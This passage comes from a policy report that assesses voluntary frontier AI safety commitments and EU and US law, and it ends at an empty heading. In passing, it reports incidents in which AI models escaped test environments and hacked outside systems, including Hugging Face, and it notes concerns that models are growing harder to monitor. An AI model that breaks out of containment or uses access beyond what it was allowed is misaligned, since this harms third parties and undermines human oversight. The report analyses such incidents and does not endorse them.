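The incidents earlier in 2026 also make it hard to tell whether the companies that signed were careful or careless. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models getting out of test environments. This could suggest adverse selection, with companies in trouble signing to repair their reputations, but these three may equally have looked harder for such incidents and been more open about them. Amazon's large number of reports about suspected abuse images showed that raw counts can be very misleading.

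The six companies include most of the leading American developers. No foreign developer is party to the accord, so it does not cover, for example, the models that China's Alibaba releases for people to run on their own computers. Nvidia could in theory act as a gatekeeper, because so many other developers need its chips, but its promise concerns its own models and does not commit it to demand anything of its customers.

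### Arguments over the accord

Supporters see the accord as evidence that the industry can govern itself. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also argued that models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. This is a fair point about government inspectors, but it also applies to the accord's own auditors.

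Huang said there was no conflict between safety and innovation. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

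Two of the signatories made more modest claims. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best-known advocate of slowing frontier development, also called it "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Basu sums up the terms less kindly as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

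Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He argues that companies gain from moving fast while the public suffers much of the harm when something goes wrong, and that a promise without penalties doesn't change those incentives.

A New York Times report published on the day of the signing is relevant to both views. It described how OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team, the accord's second layer, is little use if managers can ignore it. The fourth layer could help, because the team and the auditor would also report to independent board members. How much it helps depends on how independent those members are and whether they would delay a profitable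 model.

The accord might also make legislation less likely. In the experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, modest voluntary programmes weakened demand for strict rules only when nearly every company had joined, and the accord comes fairly close to that among leading American developers. But Trump already opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse before anyone signed, so the accord can't be a major reason that no law has passed so far. Its reference to future laws could even help supporters of legislation.

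For now, the courts are a more immediate backstop than the accord. OpenAI faces a class action over the best known of the incidents, in which its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Courts can hear such a case whether or not the developer has signed anything. The FTC, which took action against TRUSTe over its skipped reviews, might also be able to act if a signatory falsely told the public that it had an outside auditor. It would have a weaker case against a company that openly missed a deadline it had only promised to "aim" for.

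### The Dumfries House Principles

In December 2026 several developers also signed a British pledge, the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles had invited them and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and negotiations took about two months. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on UK-US relations, drafted the ten principles, which call for "a human-centred approach" to developing and using AI.

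*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. All but Microsoft had already signed the White House accord, so the principles add little to its coverage. Microsoft signed this pledge after staying out of the American one, but committing to human-centred AI is much easier than promising to hire an auditor by the end of the month.

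## The Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks

In the 2023 White House pledge, developers agreed to look for dangers in their models, but the pledge did not specify what they should do if they found any. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to decide in advance how much risk was too much, publish that limit, and hold back any model whose risk they could not keep below it.

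### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. The signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to do four things:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
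2. Set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models come to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Continue to develop or deploy a model only if the remaining risk stays below them. If no safeguards can achieve this, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all.

Signatories had to set all this out in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also endorsed a list of good practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments.

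OpenAI's framework, for example, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model meets this threshold if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

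The Seoul commitments leave companies broad discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, as food companies once set their own nutrition criteria. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer that falls behind may have little to do beyond publishing its framework. Companies may change their approach later if they publicly explain why. The commitments include no penalties and do not assign anyone to check compliance. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

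### Who published a framework

Four more companies had joined by February 2025, according to the news service MLex (2025): Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. That brought the total to 20. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's index of safety frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies.

| Status | Signatories |
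|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by June 2026 | Mistral, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute |

IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The June 2026 information comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades leading developers. The Institute's earlier table, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), counted Z.ai's framework as published, but METR did not. The Institute has since changed its entry for Z.ai.

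Some of these frameworks predate the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The other nine companies include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and the deadline plausibly prompted several of them to publish. New laws in California and the European Union have since given developers another reason to write frameworks and keep them up to date.

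### What the frameworks commit companies to

In METR's comparison, nine of the 12 published frameworks set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had all three. Fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had therefore put the central Seoul promise into a published policy. Even this count is generous, because METR recorded whether each element was present but did not score how firm the wording was.

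In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the wording of companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Low scores are not very surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised much more just by adopting commitments already in other companies' frameworks.

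The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Yet all 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. They typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The frameworks also often leave unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The company's board can reverse the leaders' decision, which is more than most frameworks provide for. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI's framework named no decision-maker, adviser or auditor.

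A strong framework may also require little of the company that wrote it. G42 scored 38 percent for governance, compared with 12 percent for Google DeepMind, 15 percent for Meta and 16 percent for xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them. The confectionery companies that gave up advertising they had rarely done were in a similar position.

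It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks, since most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had implemented most of its framework. The Institute's 2026 index reports that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. The Seoul commitments require companies to assess risks before deploying a model, but do not specify whether internal use counts as deployment.

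### Grades for signatories and non-signatories

The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and those that did not. Seven outside experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026 to grade nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Grades run from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3).

| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework | Grade | Points |
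|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Signed | Published | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Signed | None | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Signed | Published | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Signed | None | F | 0.33 |

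The signatories include both the best and the worst performer. They averaged 1.45 points, compared with 0.67 for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of that gap. The other four signatories averaged 0.80, so outside the top three, knowing whether a company signed hardly helps predict its grade.

A sample of nine companies, only two of them non-signatories, is weak evidence. The sample is also not random, because the Institute chose companies mainly for the capability of their models and made sure to include each major region. It did not grade the other 13 signatories.

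The index's design also favours signatories. Signing the Seoul commitments is one of the 37 indicators, and safety frameworks are one of the six areas. The experts relied largely on public information, so a company that does careful work but publishes little will get a poor grade. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice.

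Some of the grades reflect matters outside the Seoul commitments. For example, the experts cited the Grok images when they failed xAI on current harms, while the Seoul frameworks address severe risks such as biological weapons. xAI could have had a much better framework and still received a poor overall grade.

Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, points out that the Institute, which published the grades, has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, share its concerns. This may have made the grades harsh overall. It is less obvious why it would change the order of the companies, except that those whose leaders play down extreme risks would probably lose marks.

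Mistral, one of those companies, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, which businesses can fit with whatever safeguards they need. That may explain some of its low marks, but not the missing framework. The Seoul text makes no exception for open models, and a company can publish its thresholds even if it doesn't control how customers use its models.

Nobody has measured what share of severe AI risk the signatories account for. Seven of the nine developers in the index signed, which suggests wide coverage. But a single model could cause a catastrophe, so wide coverage is less reassuring here than for factory emissions.

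### Chinese developers

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul itself. DeepSeek has not signed the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found strong similarities between the two texts, including a promise to red-team models for severe threats.

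None of the three Chinese developers in the index had published a safety framework by June 2026, so outsiders could not tell what level of risk they would consider unacceptable. METR had not found one from MiniMax or 01.AI by December 2025 either.

Chinese law binds these companies regardless of what they have signed. Providers of generative AI must remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary and report incidents to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and report promptly. These duties mostly concern what a model produces. The Future of Life Institute notes that the rules on generative AI are not directly tied to catastrophic risks. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 encourages companies to share information about wider threats, but it is only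 guidance.

The Institute briefed its experts on these rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies purely by Western habits of publishing corporate policies. The index says the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect this regulation, and it describes leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". That criticism seems harsh for companies that answer to a regulator with real powers, though it is fairer for risks the binding rules do not address.

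Alibaba and Z.ai both earned some credit. Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Z.ai answered the Institute's survey, which xAI and Mistral did not. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only leader of the nine companies to sign the superintelligence letter.

### How the leading developers loosened their promises

The experts found that the four companies with the highest grades (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if a model became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives the dates of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind framework versions.

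| Company | Newer framework | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | The company may consider how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do |
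| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 2026 | Experts found that Meta had retreated from its earlier promise to stop development if it could not mitigate a critical risk |

Anthropic made the most far-reaching change and gave the longest explanation for it. Its original policy matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the 2026 revision the most significant so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

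Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it matches their safeguards. It makes no promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, although that is probably the most dangerous situation. A later revision clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

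The company mainly argues that if it paused alone, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The article adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved.

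Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that the highest level of security for model weights was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

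Instead of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. In some cases outside experts must review these reports and may publish their disagreements. This could tell the public more than the old policy did. But the goals are not binding, and a report that describes a serious risk does not by itself prevent the model's release.

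*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, argues that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Stelling and colleagues quote one such clause, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. The argument is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means the original commitment offered less protection than many people believed.

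The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically given up on hard commitments, and that it had already changed some of its requirements when they were inconvenient. A May 2025 revision may be an example. Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it first put its stricter safeguards into effect. Its reason was that the dangers in question did not depend much on that kind of theft.

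Google DeepMind and xAI explained their changes much less. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of both frameworks. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as speeding up AI progress to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, but the newer version refers only to "historical rates". The newer version also replaces the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". In February 2025 xAI promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications.

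The newer Google DeepMind framework is weaker in some respects, but it also covers harmful manipulation and models that resist human control. METR still counted it among the frameworks with conditions for halting development and release, whereas the Institute's experts thought the company had effectively voided its promise to pause. Both judgements can be right if the framework keeps the conditions but gives the company more freedom to decide when they apply.

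The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI, so those changes arguably broke the commitments. Anthropic made a much larger change but explained it. That explanation is enough only if a company's "approach" can include its promise to hold back a dangerous model. In that case, a signatory may withdraw the most important part of its pledge and still comply.

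Standards that depend on what competitors release can also weaken step by step. Suppose one company releases a model that makes it easier to build a biological weapon. A second company can then release an equally dangerous model, arguing that it adds little risk, and a third can do the same. Meta's earlier framework had this weakness because its threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. But the Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

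Some of these competitors, notably DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also compete with one another, and all five signed. Each had promised to hold back a model if it could not contain the risk. If these companies trusted one another to keep that promise, they would have less reason to weaken their own commitments. Signatures from the remaining developers would therefore not solve the problem unless each company could also check that the others were keeping their promises.

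In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Institute, these offers apply only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, all stop at the same time under terms they can verify. No company has committed to going first. The proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

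## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

A developer that doesn't sign the European Union's code of practice must still obey the law behind it, whereas staying out of the Seoul commitments left a developer with no obligations. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Signing the code is optional, and it is one accepted way for a company to show that it meets those duties.

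The COPPA safe harbour for children's websites works in much the same way, since certification is voluntary but the privacy rules are law. Under the EU code, however, companies sign up with the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its AI Office monitors them, so there are no private certifiers who could lose fees by being strict.

### The three chapters

Independent experts wrote the code, which came out on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter helps companies set up the copyright policy that the Act requires. Both chapters are for all providers.

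The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models are advanced enough to cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk, and the Commission can designate others. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that makers of these models must address dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Companies that sign the chapter agree to write a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories did, and to give it to the AI Office. They don't always have to publish it, so the regulator may see much more than the public does.

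Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that a developer who releases a model under a free and open licence can skip some of the technical documentation. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and the exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore can't avoid the strictest duties just by releasing their best models openly.

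### Who signed

The Commission's list in September 2026 was as follows.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, Writer, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list (examples) | Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

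The list of signatories has become shorter. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories in August 2025. The European Commission's list still included a company called Accexible in April 2026, but no longer did by September. None of the leading developers appears to have left.

Some signatories had stayed out of earlier pledges or neglected them. Black Forest Labs had signed neither of the 2024 pledges against sexual image abuse. Mistral signed at Seoul but had still not published its safety framework two years later. Companies like these had more reason to sign the EU code, because the law would have applied to them even if they had refused.

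Signing the code, like signing the Seoul commitments, is a poor guide to how careful a company is. Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, the five that had signed at least the safety chapter averaged about 1.6 points, and the other four averaged about 0.9. But the three highest-scoring developers again account for the whole gap.

### Why some companies refused

Meta rejected the entire code. According to TechInformed, the company considered the code too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path". Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, also complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. If the code did go beyond the Act, a company could reasonably decline to sign it and still intend to obey the law.

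xAI accused the rest of the code of "overreach", and objected to the copyright rules in particular. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on copyright and transparency. One might have expected a company with xAI's safety record to avoid the safety chapter, but that was the only chapter it accepted. Copyright rules affect what data a company can train on, so they may simply have looked more expensive.

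No major Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. The companies don't seem to have given public reasons, but their absence from another EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, offers a clue. About 190 organisations had signed that code by August 2026, including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but Huxiu notes that no Chinese model developer had. Lenovo was the only Chinese-funded company named.

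The commentary suggests that Chinese developers face pressure whether or not they sign European codes. If they sign and promote their models heavily in Europe, Beijing may restrict the export of model weights sooner. If they don't sign, European regulators may scrutinize them case by case. This is informed speculation. The companies may also see little to gain from signing while European customers adopt their models anyway. Siemens, for example, has built Alibaba's Qwen models into some of its industrial software.

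### What refusal costs

A signatory can point to the code when the AI Office asks how it complies. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promises that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises. A company that refuses to sign has to design its own measures and persuade the Office that they are adequate. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that such a company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that it may receive more requests for information and access to its models.

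Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, writes that signatories could expect smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry also questioned how voluntary the code is, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*.

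The code seems to have become the standard for all providers, whether or not they sign it. In Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer who represents AI providers reports that the Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Meta can refuse to sign, but it may end up doing much of what the code asks and having to explain it at greater length.

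The extra legal work that comes with refusing to sign the code is a small expense for a company the size of Meta. It is more likely to matter to a small developer, which can use the code's ready-made forms instead of hiring lawyers to draft its own.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them against model providers. That changed on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the new powers:

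| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Test a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a company to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Before it issues an order under Article 93, it usually holds talks in which the company can offer its own commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding. A voluntary promise can thus become enforceable, which was never possible with the White House pledges.

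The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

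It is unclear whether the Commission has treated non-signatories worse than signatories. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. Signatories are more likely to have it, since they belong to a task force that the AI Office chairs. But the Commission did not name the recipients, and there is no public evidence that it has singled out Meta or anyone else for refusing to sign.

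Signing the code has not spared companies from scrutiny either. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code, for more details about recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

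The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or ordered a model off the market so far. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, and that the Act was "fully enforced". "Fully enforced" was an overstatement, because the procedural rules for fines were still in draft a month later, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

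The AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that blames slow enforcement on shortages of staff and money. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has also criticised its efforts.

The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, a gap that more staff would not fix. This exemption made it uncertain whether the Act applied when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face.

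Much also depends on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to develop its own ways to verify companies' claims, such as how much computing power they use. That figure helps determine whether the strictest rules apply. They also asked the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

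### California and New York

Two American states have made publishing a safety framework a legal duty. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties and was amended to bring it closer to California's law.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
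|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the strictest duties | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California's |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

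A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Few companies of that size would delay a profitable model to avoid a $1 million fine, although a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general could do more damage.

Both states also require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The Seoul commitments were vague about such models.

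The federal government has tried to stop such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt to pass a ban failed that December. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*.

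Some members of Congress want stricter federal rules instead. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a violation lasting five days could cost more than California's maximum.

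### Developers still outside the law

A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales could train an extremely capable model without having to publish a framework in California, though it would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model. The EU has no revenue threshold, and even a small company can be fined up to €15 million, which would be 15 percent of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million.

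Thresholds based on computing power can also miss developers that train capable models using little of it. DeepSeek's success led EU officials to consider changing theirs, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The Commission's power to designate individual models helps if it notices them in time.

Enforcing any of these laws against a company with no offices or staff in the jurisdiction is even harder. The EU could order a Chinese developer to withdraw an open model, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Neither state law requires an American business that only runs one of these models to write a framework.

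### Does the law burden the wrong firms?

Critics of such laws argue that they mostly add work for companies that already behave well. This is largely true of California's SB 53, since the leading American developers had all published frameworks before it took effect. Six months later, in June 2026, four companies in the AI Safety Index still had no published framework, and all four were based outside the United States.

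A stronger version of the objection is that SB 53 may lead careful developers to weaken their frameworks. The law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but largely leaves it to decide how demanding that framework is, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. Several leading developers were already weakening their frameworks for competitive reasons, and the law allows this as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

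Supporters can answer that a company may abandon a voluntary framework at any time. Under SB 53, a large developer can weaken its framework but can't withdraw it, and can face penalties for ignoring it. Although the law has done little so far to bring in new companies, it makes leaving much harder for those already covered.

The EU's approach answers the objection better. It sets some duties instead of relying entirely on each company's promises, and its lower threshold covers more developers. A careful company can sign the code and reuse much of its existing work, while one that ignores informal questions gets a formal request it must answer. The August requests followed this pattern, at least on copyright. But many developers had published little or nothing about their training data a year after the Act required it, so the legal duty alone did not produce compliance. The Commission can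 now fine them but has not yet shown that it will.

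## What the cases share, and how frontier AI differs from children's media

Here are the answers to the five questions for all nine cases.

| Case | Who signed | Their share of the harm | Did they comply? | What did the others do? | Could anyone reach the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Large, well-known and dirtier chemical firms | About a third of plants, probably more of the pollution | Codes set no targets; fewer accidents, no clear cut in pollution | Cut pollution at least as fast | Only through the law |
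| Food advertising pledges | Big food brands, few restaurants | 71% of food ads children saw on TV in 2007 | Almost always, under narrow rules | Advertised twice as much on general TV by 2016 | Some online publishers could |
| Age ratings | Major studios, game publishers and retailers | Unknown, probably most shop sales | Well for games, poorly for music | Lesser-known cinemas were laxer | Console makers and big shops could |
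| Privacy seals | A few operators, some of them large | Unknown | Certified apps did no better overall | Over half of all tested apps may have broken the law | The FTC could, but rarely did |
| CARU | Nobody has to sign | Unknown | Companies agreed in 9 of 10 recent cases | CARU can open cases against them too | The FTC can, if a law applies |
| AI child-safety pledges | Most leading developers, not xAI | Unknown | Unevenly, by their own reports | xAI's Grok made millions of sexualised images | Law and suppliers, mostly after the harm |
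| White House AI pledges | 15 companies in 2023, Apple in 2024, six in 2026 | Unknown | Met about half of the 2023 indicators; 2026 deadlines still to come | Nobody has scored them | Courts can |
| Seoul commitments | 20 developers | Unknown | 12 published frameworks; the leaders later loosened theirs | Two scored about as low as the weaker signatories | Only through separate laws |
| EU code of practice | 21 companies in full, xAI in part | Unknown | Too early to tell | Still have the same legal duties | The European Commission can |

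Nobody has measured the signatories' share of the harm in any of the four AI cases. Factories have to report their emissions, and ratings companies count television advertisements, but no comparable figure exists for the risk each AI developer creates. The only available measure is the number of signatures, which is a poor substitute.

### What went wrong

In the cases with the best data, the biggest problem was that the promises were weak. A chemical company could follow Responsible Care's pollution code and keep polluting, and food companies kept a promise that excluded most of the programmes children watched. The Seoul commitments have a similar weakness, because each developer sets its own limit on risk and can later change it.

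Poor compliance was the main problem in music shops and among the Seoul signatories that missed the deadline for publishing a framework. Certifiers failed with the privacy seals and could fail again under the 2026 White House accord, because each developer will choose and pay its own auditor.

Firms outside the voluntary commitments caused the most visible harm in the Grok case. Such firms also place most of the remaining food advertising on children's channels, now that pledge members have largely stopped advertising there.

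Companies that do not sign a pledge matter more when the pledge is stricter. If a pledge requires little, non-signatories behave much like signatories. A stricter pledge prevents more of the harm signatories would cause, so non-signatories account for a larger share of the harm that remains. It also gives reluctant companies more reason not to sign. The long lists of signatories to AI pledges may therefore partly reflect how little the pledges require.

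### What reached firms outside the programmes

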